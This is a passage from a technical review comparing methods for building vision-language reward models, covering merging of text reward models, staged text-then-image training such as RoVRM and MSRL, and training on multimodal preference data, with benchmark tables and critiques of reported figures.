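With DeepSeek's text model and about 4,000 examples, three passes over the data took roughly two hours. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rose from 44.7 to 47.7, and its MathVerse score rose from 41.4 to 43.9, whereas plain merging had cut it to 33.2. Much of the advantage over merging comes from training at all, however. Fine-tuning on the same examples without the text model gave an average of 45.1, so the steering added 2.6 points. Huang, Ye and their co-authors later reproduced DRIFT and found a smaller effect overall. They measured gains over the original VLM of 2.3 points on MathVista, 0.1 on MathVision and 0.6 on MathVerse, while the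 *DRIFT* paper reports 2.0, 1.6 and 2.5.

A variant that adds $\Delta$ to the gradient without scaling it to the gradient's size reached only 25.9% accuracy on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, compared with 45.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. This variant amounts to merging gradually, so its failure fits the idea that the size of the move towards the text model causes the damage.

DRIFT could in principle train a vision-language reward model, with a text reward model as its text model, preference pairs with images as its examples, and the Bradley-Terry loss. The method would still need multimodal preference data, although a few thousand pairs would be far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in the usual training sets.

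### Merging only part of the difference

FRISM keeps the merge but splits the text model's change into pieces and decides how much of each piece to add. For each weight matrix, a singular value decomposition writes the task vector as a sum of simple matrices $B_i$, each with its own direction and a size $s_i$. The merged layer is

$$\theta^M = \theta^V + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(g_i)\,B_i$$

where the sigmoid $\sigma(g_i)$, a number between 0 and 1, acts as a gate on piece $i$. Only the gates change during training. The loss has two parts. The first penalizes differences between the merged model's word predictions and the original VLM's on VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their photographs. The second rewards large gates. Without it, the easiest solution would be to close every gate and recover the original VLM.

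In the approximation Huang, Ye and colleagues use, training shrinks a gate when $h_i > 2\alpha s_i^2$ and opens it otherwise. Here $h_i$ measures how sharply the VLM's loss curves along $B_i$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the second part of the loss. The method therefore adds as much of the text model as it can without harming the VLM's vision too much. The loss does not measure whether the added pieces improve reasoning.

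On Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DeepSeek's model, where plain merging collapsed, FRISM raised the reasoning average from 47.4 to 49.4 and barely changed perception, which went from 82.9 to 83.0. It gained 1.8 points with a 3-billion-parameter VLM and 2.4 points with the 32-billion-parameter one. Training 530,000 gates took about half an hour. Using one gate per layer instead of one per piece raised the 7B average to only 47.9, so most of the gain comes from the finer control.

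FRISM is attractive for reward models because it needs no preference labels, but its loss would need to change. The first term keeps the merged model's predictions close to the VLM's, which helps the backbone stay compatible with the copied adapter but not with the copied reward head. A version for reward models could add a term that keeps the merged model's scores on text-only pairs close to those of the text reward model.

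#### Merging only the shared neurons

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restrict the merge to neurons that both parents use. They define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix and count it as active if removing it changes the model's output by more than a set threshold. They ran text models on school mathematics and VLMs on geometry problems with diagrams. They found 6,312 neurons that were active in at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, of which 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both.

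If training had scrambled the order of the units, neurons at matching positions would rarely be important in both models. The overlap therefore suggests that the Qwen pair still shares the order it inherited, and that its difficulties with merging more likely come from the size and direction of the changes. The evidence is indirect because Qwen2.5-Math is only the parent of the DeepSeek model that merged so badly.

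The method then computes the difference between the text model and the VLM, takes a low-rank approximation of it, and adds a fraction of the result at the shared neurons only. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised one MathVista score from 37.5 to 42.1 and another, with step-by-step prompting, from 48.8 to 53.3. Scores on perception tests stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Some of the baselines look unreliable. The unmerged 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored lower on both MathVista measures than the 3-billion-parameter version, the opposite of what one would expect. A 4-billion-parameter InternVL model scored zero on the vision half of MMMU-Pro before merging and 18.6% after. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so the zero probably reflects answers that the scoring program could not read. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a change in how the models present their answers.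 Cui and colleagues also tested averaging, DARE and a layer-by-layer method on the shared neurons, with similar gains in mathematics. They did not include an ordinary merge of all the weights, so we can't tell from their comparison how much the restriction to shared neurons contributes.

#### Transferring only the last round of training

A text model's difference from the common ancestor can include training that has nothing to do with the skill in question. For a reward model built on an instruction-tuned model, it includes both the instruction tuning and the preference training. Subtracting the weights from which preference training began, $\theta^{P}$, leaves only the preference change:

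$$\theta^M = \theta^V + (\theta^R - \theta^P)$$

If most of the drift happened before preference training, adding only the weight changes from preference training alters the VLM much less than adding the whole difference. This requires the exact checkpoint from which the reward model's developers started, which is often public. It would not solve the reward head's problem, because the head would still receive hidden states close to the VLM's own.

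*DRIFT* includes the closest existing test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues steered gradients with the difference between DeepSeek's model and the math model it was trained from, which isolates the last round of reasoning training. Steering with this narrower difference averaged 45.6, only half a point above ordinary fine-tuning, while steering with the whole difference between DeepSeek's model and the VLM averaged 47.7. The researchers suggest that the narrower change fits image features less well. Directly merging a small preference change could still turn out differently, because this experiment tested gradient steering for reasoning.

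## What is gained by training on text preferences first and images later?

Unlike merging, text initialization ends with training on images, which can correct damage from the text stage. In the best-documented case, it raised macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 66.6% to 75.9%. The text stage clearly helped, but it also made up about nine tenths of the reinforcement learning, and no published control separates the effect of the text preferences from that of the additional training.

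### Starting from a text reward model or from a VLM

Developers can attach vision components to a finished text reward model, or they can take a complete VLM and train its backbone on text preferences before training it on image pairs.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta built a vision reward model for Llama 3. Meta took the self-attention layers from its finished language reward model and kept them frozen. It took the vision encoder and cross-attention layers from its instruction-tuned VLM and trained them further on image preferences. Meta reports that freezing the language layers generally improved accuracy but gives no figures.

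Meta's design has the same parts as a merged model but leaves the text reward model's layers unmixed, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ in weighted averaging. Li and colleagues note that Meta's way of training the adapter lets developers swap in other Llama 3.1 models without retraining. Meta's vision parts therefore probably fitted the reward model's layers fairly well from the start, and training could improve the fit. A developer copying this design still needs a text reward model closely related to the VLM.

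The best-known early vision-language reward model had no text preference stage. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built it to train LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* as the first VLM trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They started the reward model from their instruction-tuned VLM so that it would have basic visual skills, then trained it on 10,000 human comparisons that cost $3,000.

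That reward model sometimes failed to notice invented details, and the VLM learned to write longer answers instead of more truthful ones. To address this, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model captions along with each image. For photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned pictures, it received all five human-written captions. With this change, the VLM's average score on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about hallucination, rose from 1.8 to 2.1 on a scale that goes up to 6. The captions may not explain the whole gain, because the method also penalized long answers and wrong choices on questions with known answers. Later researchers instead used captions as a training stage between text and images.

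### Why one backbone is enough

Training a VLM's own backbone on text preferences avoids the mismatch that merging in a second set of weights can create between the adapter and the reward head. A scoring model learns its reward head on the same backbone that will later process images, and a model that writes verdicts keeps its output layer.

Text training still moves the backbone away from the weights the vision parts were trained with, and a large enough move could damage vision for the same reason a merge does. Unlike merging, though, this method has a next stage that trains on images. If the backbone has started to process the image vectors incorrectly, the loss on image pairs rises and training corrects the weights.

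One published test of this approach uses InternVL3.5, a family of VLMs. Its smaller members are built on Qwen3 language models, and reward merging seems to be untested for these models.

### RoVRM

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *RoVRM* on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a modest VLM by 2024 standards. They gave it a reward head and trained it in three phases with the Bradley-Terry loss (or its extension to rankings of more than two answers).

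1. **Text preferences.** The data came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 instructions with four answers each, or more than 340,000 pairs.
2. **Captions in place of images.** They took image preference pairs and replaced each picture with a description. Where COCO had human captions they used those, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the rest.
3. **Real images.** The model trained on pairs from RLAIF-V with the pictures restored.

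Training on captions before images introduces the new task and the new form of input separately. The model first learns to check answers to questions about pictures against written descriptions, using the language skills it already has, and then moves on to the pictures themselves. The learning rate was twenty times lower in the second and third phases than in the first, which also limits how much of the earlier learning they can overwrite.

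#### Choosing the text data

Preferences from one kind of data can conflict with those from another. RoVRM therefore selects examples that should push the model in the direction the next phase will need. Wang and colleagues first trained a rough reward model on 5,000 samples. For each candidate sample, they computed the gradient of the loss, which describes how training on that sample would change the weights, and compressed it to 8,192 numbers. They then measured how far each text sample's gradient $g_i^t$ lay from the gradients $g_j^c$ of 5,000 caption samples:

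$$c_i = \frac{1}{5000}\sum_{j=1}^{5000} \text{OT}(g_i^t, g_j^c)$$

OT stands for optimal transport, which measures the lowest cost of rearranging one distribution into another. A low $c_i$ marks a text sample that should transfer easily. (The paper defines the distance as the sum of the transport plan, but a plan that moves a fixed total amount always has the same sum, so the distance is presumably the plan's total cost.)

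RoVRM selects its data in the reverse of the training order, using the image pairs to choose caption pairs and the chosen caption pairs to choose text samples. It kept 20,000 text samples and 10,000 caption samples. Doubling the text to 40,000 samples gave worse results. The selection took about half a day on a machine with eight GPUs.

#### What each phase contributed

Wang and colleagues measured how much the reward model improved the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, either when it picked the best of eight answers or when it served as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL). They did not test it on preference pairs. In the table, AMBER is a hallucination rate, so lower is better. LLaVA-Bench is a GPT-4 grade, and MM-Instruct is the share of comparisons won against a larger VLM's answers, also judged by GPT-4.

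| Reward model | AMBER, best of 8 | LLaVA-Bench, best of 8 | MM-Instruct, best of 8 | AMBER, RL | LLaVA-Bench, RL | MM-Instruct, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 37.1 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| Image pairs only | 29.0 | 73.6 | 57.7 | 29.1 | 72.8 | 51.1 |
| All three phases | 23.9 | 82.0 | 61.9 | 23.4 | 78.3 | 58.7 |
| No text phase | 26.7 | 71.3 | 59.5 | 35.0 | 73.0 | 51.9 |
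| No caption phase | 24.9 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 28.2 | 76.1 | 55.6 |
| All data, no selection | 25.1 | 80.6 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 75.2 | 53.7 |
| Random selection | 26.9 | 77.2 | 58.5 | 24.3 | 74.2 | 54.4 |

The full method beat the model trained on image pairs alone on all six measures. The hallucination rate was 5.1 points lower in best-of-8 selection and 5.7 points lower in reinforcement learning. Part of the reduction in reinforcement learning may come from the VLM saying less, since it named 48.2% of the objects in AMBER's pictures, down from 50.3%. The paper's headline reduction of 13.2 points compares RoVRM with using no reward model.

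The text phase matters most. Without it, the LLaVA-Bench score in best-of-8 selection dropped by 10.7 points, falling below the score for image pairs alone. Captions without the text phase therefore helped little, and in reinforcement learning the resulting model hallucinated more than the one trained only on images. Training with the text phase but no captions still beat training on image pairs alone on five of the six measures. The caption phase seems to work mainly by helping the model use what it learned from text.

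Data selection has a less consistent effect. In best-of-8 selection, training on all the data came close to the full method. In reinforcement learning, training on all the data raised the hallucination rate to 32.2%, above the 29.1% for image pairs alone, yet a random selection of the data reached 24.3%. These inconsistent results suggest that single reinforcement learning runs vary a lot. The tests are also small. LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions, so a handful of answers can change the score by a few points.

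Human judgments support the main comparison. Two evaluators compared answers chosen with RoVRM and with the image-only reward model, and preferred RoVRM's 60 times and the other model's 35 times, with 64 ties. After reinforcement learning, the count was 69 to 38 in RoVRM's favor, with 52 ties. Both differences are statistically significant. The ordering was the same when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the stronger LLaVA-NeXT models, but some gains were smaller, such as 1.6 points on LLaVA-Bench for the 13-billion-parameter model in best-of-8 selection.

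#### How few image pairs are enough

After training on text preferences, RoVRM needed only 5,000 image pairs to match a reward model trained on all 83,000 in RLAIF-V. This is the strongest practical argument for text initialization, because image pairs are expensive to label. Using no image pairs at all worked less well, especially in reinforcement learning.

### MSRL

Two years later, members of the same research group applied the idea to a reward model that writes verdicts. In MSRL, Wang and colleagues train with reinforcement learning, which gives the reward model a different learning signal. For each pair it writes its reasoning and then names the better answer. It earns one point for following the required format and one for choosing the answer that the label marks as better. The training loss is

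$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{accuracy}}\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

where the last term penalizes the model for moving far from its previous version, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. (The paper prints a minus sign before that term, which would reward drifting away, so the sign is presumably a slip.) The model writes eight judgments per example, and training makes the ones that earned more than the group's average more likely.

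#### The stages

In the text stage, the model first imitates 40,000 comparisons that come with written reasoning, which teaches it the format. It then trains with reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs. Throughout this stage, Wang and colleagues freeze the vision encoder and the projector (this VLM's adapter) but let the backbone change. Text examples never pass through the frozen parts, so those parts would have zero gradients anyway. Freezing them mainly prevents side effects such as weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step.

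**Captions.** Wang and colleagues continue reinforcement learning on 19,442 preference examples about images and videos, replacing the visuals with descriptions written by GPT-5. In some examples, the model judges which of two answers about an image is better, and in others, which of two generated images better fits a prompt. It earns an extra 0.2 points for correctly naming the kind of task. They also mix in one earlier text example for every five new ones to keep the model from forgetting the text preferences.

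The caption-trained model then acts as a teacher for a student version of itself that sees images. The teacher writes several judgments of each example from the caption, and the procedure keeps the most confident one that agrees with the majority verdict and follows the required format. The student sees the image and learns to write the caption followed by that judgment. This step needs no preference labels. It trains the model to describe the image in words before judging, so that it can apply what it learned from text.

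The last training stage is reinforcement learning on 20,038 examples with real images and videos. Only 8,000 of them are comparisons of two answers about an image. The vision encoder and the projector are trainable from the caption stage on.

Wang and colleagues present MSRL as needing no additional multimodal annotation. However, the caption stage uses human or AI labels from image datasets, with the images converted to text. Counting both stages, the method uses up to 39,000 labelled multimodal examples.

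#### Results by category

The comparison model in the table is an InternVL3.5 of the same size. Wang and colleagues trained it to pick the better answer using the same multimodal preference data, but without written reasoning or reinforcement learning. The overall figures can be calculated from the category scores.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
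| 4B, image data only | 56.6 | 65.4 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| 4B, MSRL | 62.4 | 80.5 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| 8B, image data only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| 8B, MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

Macro accuracy rises by about nine points at both model sizes, but the largest gains are in different categories. The 8-billion-parameter model improves by 18.2 points on general pairs and 3.7 on hallucination pairs, while the 4-billion-parameter model improves by 5.8 points on general pairs and 15.1 on hallucination pairs. The general category is small, so macro accuracy overstates the larger model's improvement. Over all pairs, the smaller model gains almost 12 points and the larger one 6.4.

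If the model learned to judge style from text and to check facts from images, the gains should follow the same pattern at both model sizes. Only the 8B result fits this explanation. Each figure comes from one training run, and a second run might distribute the gains differently.

On Multimodal RewardBench, the 8B model scores 76.2% after training on image data alone and 80.5% with MSRL. The unmodified InternVL3.5-8B scores 75.8%, so training on image data alone added only 0.4 points. About 70% of MSRL's gain comes from safety questions, where the score rises by 12.1 points. The combined score for general and reasoning questions falls from 65.7% to 64.2%. On VL-RewardBench, the model gained most on these same broad kinds of question, so that improvement may depend partly on how VL-RewardBench's makers chose its pairs.

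#### Scaling from 1B to 14B

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They report that MSRL beat both kinds of image-only reward model at every size and that accuracy rose as they added text data. They also say that larger models benefited more, but the macro gains at 4B and 8B are practically equal (9.2 and 9.3 points), so the evidence for this comes from the 1B and 14B models.

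They also compared 5,000 and 20,000 image examples in the last stage and found that 5,000 gave most of the improvement. RoVRM's result with 5,000 image pairs is consistent with this, although the two reward models work differently.

### Do the gains come from the text preferences?

Wang and colleagues removed MSRL's stages one at a time from the 8B model and measured the effect on VL-RewardBench.

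| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| No text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| No caption training | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| No distillation | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| No image stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Image data only, no reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |

Removing the text stage lowers the score by 7.1 points, more than twice as much as removing any other stage. The version without it was still trained with reinforcement learning on captions and images, but it beats the comparison model by only 2.2 points. Reinforcement learning on the available image data was therefore not enough to produce the full gain.

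However, this ablation removes several things at once. The text stage supplies about 91% of the examples used for reinforcement learning, so the shortened version also got far less training. A control with equal training and no text would have to repeat the 39,000 multimodal examples about ten times. It might overfit, which would itself be an argument for text data, but neither MSRL nor RoVRM includes such a run.

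Removing the text stage also removed the 40,000 examples with written reasoning, so the model trained without it began reinforcement learning with no practice in the format and no worked comparisons. Some of the 7.1 points may come from that missing preparation, which a developer could supply without large-scale training on text preferences. Accuracy rose with more text data, which is evidence that the missing preparation doesn't explain all 7.1 points, provided that every model on the curve had the same preparation.

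MSRL's 8B model also improved at choosing between generated images (from 70.2% to 75.7%) and between generated videos (from 68.3% to 81.4% on one test and from 78.2% to 80.1% on another). Text preferences contain no information about what makes a picture or a video look good, so if the text stage caused these gains, it probably did so by teaching the model to compare two candidates carefully and reach a verdict. In that case, practice on text problems with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, might work almost as well as preference data. But the gains could also come from a later stage, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning and Wang and colleagues did not run the stage-by-stage ablation on these tasks.

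RoVRM gives better evidence that the content of the text matters, because Wang and colleagues varied the text dataset. The hallucination rate after reinforcement learning was 23.4% with UltraFeedback, 32.7% with a dataset built around helpfulness, and 29.1% with image pairs alone. The helpfulness dataset also led to a lower MM-Instruct win rate than image pairs alone. If training on any text preferences were enough, the two text datasets should have given closer results. They also differ in size, but a third dataset, smaller than either, gave a hallucination rate of 26.5%.

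The order of training matters too. When Wang and colleagues mixed RoVRM's text, caption and image data into a single training run, the advantage disappeared:

| Order of training | AMBER, best of 8 | LLaVA-Bench, best of 8 | AMBER, RL | LLaVA-Bench, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then captions, then images | 23.9 | 82.0 | 23.4 | 78.3 |
| Text and captions mixed, then images | 26.5 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 70.9 |
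| Text, then captions and images mixed | 26.6 | 76.7 | 25.8 | 72.2 |
| All mixed | 31.1 | 74.1 | 38.5 | 68.0 |

The mixed run did worse than training on image pairs alone on three of these four measures, despite having more data. This does not show that mixing text and image data must fail, because the learning rate changed along with the order. The staged runs used a lower rate for later data, while the mixed run used a single rate. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of finding a good ratio between the datasets.

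### Does the model forget?

A model trained in stages can lose an earlier skill while learning a later one. Here, it could forget how to use images during the text stage, or forget its text preferences during the image stage.

The evidence on whether the text stage harms the model's handling of images is indirect. Freezing the vision encoder keeps its image vectors unchanged, but the backbone has to interpret them, and the 400,000 text examples don't train it to keep doing that well. Lasting damage should show up on questions that depend on the picture. MSRL's final 8B model beats the image-only model on hallucination pairs and on the visual question answering part of Multimodal RewardBench (88.6% against 87.3%), so any damage was gone by the end. Scores on image pairs immediately before and after the text stage would show whether the later stages repaired a loss or there was none.

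For text preferences, MSRL relies on replay, and Wang and colleagues tested how much of it the caption stage needs. They converted VL-RewardBench's pictures into captions and measured accuracy on that version:

| Caption examples per text example | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | captions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

The captions-only result is 0.9 points below the best mixture and above two of the other mixtures. The paper calls this a clear degradation caused by forgetting, but the gap is smaller than one standard error, which is about 1.2 points on 1,250 pairs. The experiment therefore gives no real evidence that forgetting occurred or that replay prevented it. The test also consists of captions, so it measures how well the model judges described images, not whether it kept its text preferences. Testing for that loss would require ordinary text pairs,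 such as those in RewardBench.

Neither MSRL nor RoVRM was tested that way. The closest result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained one VLM-based reward model on text pairs alone and another on a larger mixture of text and image pairs. The mixture brought no improvement on two text benchmarks. Text-only language models trained on the same text pairs judged text better than the VLM did. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a separate reward model for questions without images. Because they mixed the data instead of training in sequence, their experiment can't show how much a staged model forgets. It does suggest that a developer who needs good judgments of text should keep the text reward model, even after building a vision-language one.

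## How do these methods compare with training on multimodal preference data?

On VL-RewardBench, the best reward model trained mainly on image preferences beats the best merged model by about 17 points. It beats MSRL, which was trained mostly on text, by only about five points, and MSRL beats several models trained mainly on images. No study has compared merging, text initialization and image-preference training on the same VLM, so part of the lead over merging probably comes from newer backbones. Another part probably comes from training pairs that resemble the test.

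### Scores across studies

| Model | VLM | Preference data | Training | Macro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best merge by macro accuracy | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 400 image pairs, for tuning only | none; a few hours on ordinary processors | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 190k pairs, 70% with images | images first, then text | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | InternLM-XComposer2.5, 7B | multimodal pairs with AI labels | scoring model | 70.0 | 65.8 |
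| R1-Reward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 200k multimodal pairs | written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | proprietary | none added | prompted as a judge | 73.4 | 77.3 |
| MSRL, 8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 440k text, about 40k multimodal | reinforcement learning in stages | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| BaseReward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8M pairs, 80% with images | 64 H100 processors | 80.9 | 82.2 |

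The scores for IXC-2.5-Reward and R1-Reward come from the comparison Zhang and colleagues published with their own scoring model, BaseReward. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in the MSRL paper, and the overall figures for it and for MSRL are calculated from their category scores. MSRL's macro score rises to 77.5 with a majority vote over 16 judgments of each pair.

In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of text initialization, training first on image pairs and adding text pairs in a second stage. Their data include about 50,000 mathematics and science pairs that human annotators judged. For the rest, they used a preliminary reward model to find weak preferred answers and had GPT-4o rewrite them. The rewriting makes the preferences clearer, but it also puts GPT-4o's style in many of the preferred answers, and a reward model can learn to recognize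 that style without checking the image.

The choice between macro and overall accuracy matters most for IXC-2.5-Reward, a dedicated reward model from early 2025. It leads the best merge, which needed no gradient steps, by 6.4 points on macro accuracy, but their overall accuracy on the 1,250 pairs is nearly the same. IXC-2.5-Reward scores 84.7% on the 183 general pairs, against 63.4% for the merge, but the merge does better on the 749 hallucination pairs (68.9% against 62.5%).

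Li and colleagues claim that their merged models match commercial models, but they compared them with models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the best of which reached a macro average of 62.5%. Gemini 3 Pro now leads the best merge by almost ten points, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller commercial model, scores 70.9%.

#### Why the rows are only roughly comparable

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on several VLMs to measure how much the backbone matters. On VL-RewardBench, InternVL2-8B reached 69.8% overall, InternVL3-8B 74.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 79.8%. These models are nearly the same size, yet the ten-point spread between them is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring rows in the table. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored only three points higher than the 7-billion-parameter one. The comparison did not include Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the VLM used in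 the merged models, so we don't know how well it would do after the same training.

The untrained VLMs also start from different levels. As judges, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scores 42.8% macro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 49.5% and InternVL3.5-8B 52.7%. From these starting points, merging adds 20.8 points, Skywork-VL Reward 19.5, MSRL 23.2 and BaseReward 31.4. Merging looks better by this measure, but gains from below 50% are weak evidence of better judgment on this benchmark.

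A fairer comparison for merging may be a model trained on little image data. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary scoring model, built on InternVL3.5-8B, with the same limited multimodal data they used for MSRL. It beat the best merge by less than a point on the macro score (64.3%) and by almost four points overall (69.2%).

BaseReward's category scores don't match its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench. Weighting them by the benchmark's category sizes gives 86.1%, but the paper reports 82.2%. The same calculation for R1-Reward gives 77.2%, compared with a published 71.9%. The BaseReward paper's results on reward heads are consistent with a grouping in which hallucination pairs make up about 35% of the test instead of 60%. The macro averages for BaseReward and R1-Reward probably use categories drawn differently from the benchmark's, so overall accuracy is the safer comparison for these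 two models.

R1-Reward's general and reasoning scores are also swapped between two of the paper's tables. That casts doubt on BaseReward's 81.8% for reasoning, which would be exceptional for a model that outputs a single score. Skywork-VL Reward gets 61.0% on reasoning pairs, two points less than its untrained backbone, and IXC-2.5-Reward gets 62.9%. The merged models score between 51% and 61%. By contrast, MSRL, which writes out its reasoning, reaches 74.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro reaches 86.7%. Training on image preferences alone does not seem to make a scoring model much better at checking worked solutions than training on text preferences does.

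Overlap between training and test data may favour the models trained on images. Three of VL-RewardBench's sources, RLAIF-V, RLHF-V and VLFeedback, also supplied training data for BaseReward, the last two through the R1-Reward data. Skywork-VL Reward also trained on RLAIF-V. Even if no pairs are identical, these models have trained on the same kinds of questions and errors that the benchmark contains.

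The ranking also changes on Multimodal RewardBench, where R1-Reward scores 82.2% and BaseReward 72.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the lack of programming preferences in BaseReward's data. MSRL scores 80.5%, but that figure uses a different average, under which R1-Reward scores 80.0%. Nobody has published Multimodal RewardBench scores for the merged models.

### What text data can and cannot replace

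The most useful evidence on text data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on each of eleven datasets and tested each reward model on images and on text. Training a VLM only on text pairs amounts to text initialization without the image stage.

The table shows the seven datasets kept for BaseReward. The hallucination column refers to VL-RewardBench, and the text column averages two text-only benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

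| Training data | Type | Pairs | Hallucination | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | image | 83k | 92.4 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| MMPR v1.2 | image | 2M | 95.5 | 78.7 | 69.8 | 64.7 |
| R1-Reward data | image | 200k | 78.4 | 75.6 | 61.7 | 71.2 |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs | text | 63k | 62.6 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 76.9 |
| Tulu 3 preferences | text | 65k | 60.4 | 55.1 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
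| Olmo 2 preferences | text | 378k | 57.6 | 59.8 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| Other text (WildChat and more) | text | 63k | 61.6 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 65.1 |

The paper reports summary scores in one table and category scores in another, and some of the numbers differ. The hallucination column comes from the category table and the other scores from the summary table. For the R1-Reward data, the Multimodal RewardBench score is 67.9% in the category table but 61.7% in the summary table. For the text datasets, the category table has higher VL-RewardBench averages, such as 61.9% instead of 55.1% for Tulu 3. Its reasoning scores for those rows are identical to the averages, probably because of a copying error.

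On Multimodal RewardBench, the text datasets do as well as the image datasets or better, even when the higher figure for the R1-Reward data is used. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the safety and mathematics examples in the text data. The category scores only partly support this explanation, because MMPR, an image dataset, produced the best safety score (97.7%) and the R1-Reward data produced the best mathematics score (79.0%). Text data has a more consistent advantage over RLAIF-V and MMPR on general preference questions, where models trained on text score 57% to 66% and those trained on the other two score about 50%.

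The text-trained models also did well on visual question answering, scoring 83.0% to 85.8%, compared with 79.5% to 84.1% for the image-trained models. The VLM already had the visual skills these questions require, so learning to score answers from text was enough.

In detecting invented details, however, all three image datasets beat all four text datasets by at least 15 points. Text training left accuracy on hallucination pairs at 58% to 63%, while RLAIF-V and MMPR raised it above 92%. Part of that difference may reflect the overlap in sources, since the R1-Reward data, a broader mixture, reached only 78.4%.

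Merging gives similar results on these pairs. The four better merges with Tulu-2.5-RM scored 58% to 62% on hallucination pairs, and the four better merges with Tulu-3-RM scored 66% to 74%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different VLMs and apparently grouped the pairs differently. Still, it suggests that merging in a text reward model and training on text preferences bring a reward model to roughly the same level, and that image pairs provide most of the remaining improvement.

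#### More data, and a different reward head

BaseReward was trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, with about 70% from MMPR. A model trained only on MMPR scored 78.7% macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench. Adding the other six datasets raised that by about two points and accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench by three. A model trained on the 200,000 pairs of R1-Reward data scored 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, so a developer with much less data could get within about five points of BaseReward on that benchmark.

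Dataset size was a poor predictor of quality. SHP, a collection of 348,000 text preferences, gave 35.9% on VL-RewardBench. Omni-Align, with 120,000 multimodal pairs, gave 30.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, far below chance. Zhang and colleagues left out both datasets and a small multimodal set called MMIF.

Training also lets developers choose the reward head, whereas a merged model has to copy an existing one. With the R1-Reward data, a linear head gave 70.3% macro accuracy, and two layers with a smooth nonlinear function between them gave 75.6%. Three layers gave 70.8%, four 68.6% and five 72.7%. This irregular pattern suggests that accuracy varies by several points between training runs for reasons unrelated to the head's design, so the five-point gain from using two layers is uncertain.

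### Combining scores in place of weights

Developers can also combine reward models by averaging their scores, which does not require a shared ancestor or even the same architecture. Given $K$ models, the combined score is

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y)$$

Each model runs on its own weights, so every vision encoder and reward head is used with the backbone it was trained with. This requires running $K$ models for each answer.

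Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on the seven datasets and averaged their scores. They averaged multimodal accuracy over three benchmarks and text accuracy over two.

| Reward model | Multimodal | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Both, weighted by validation accuracy | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Both, weighted by average score gap | 80.4 | 77.7 |
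| Both, plain average | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Both, plus a text reward model | 82.6 | 82.7 |

The plain average beat both weighted versions and needed no validation data. Its multimodal accuracy was higher than either model's, but its text accuracy was slightly lower than InternVL3's. Adding a text reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model trained only on the text pairs, raised text accuracy by two points.

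Accuracy on all three image benchmarks is identical to the decimal with and without the text model. If the text model's scores had been averaged in on image questions, at least a few of the thousands of comparisons should have changed, so Zhang and colleagues probably used the text model only on text. If so, the experiment shows that a text reward model helps with text but doesn't test whether its scores would help with images.

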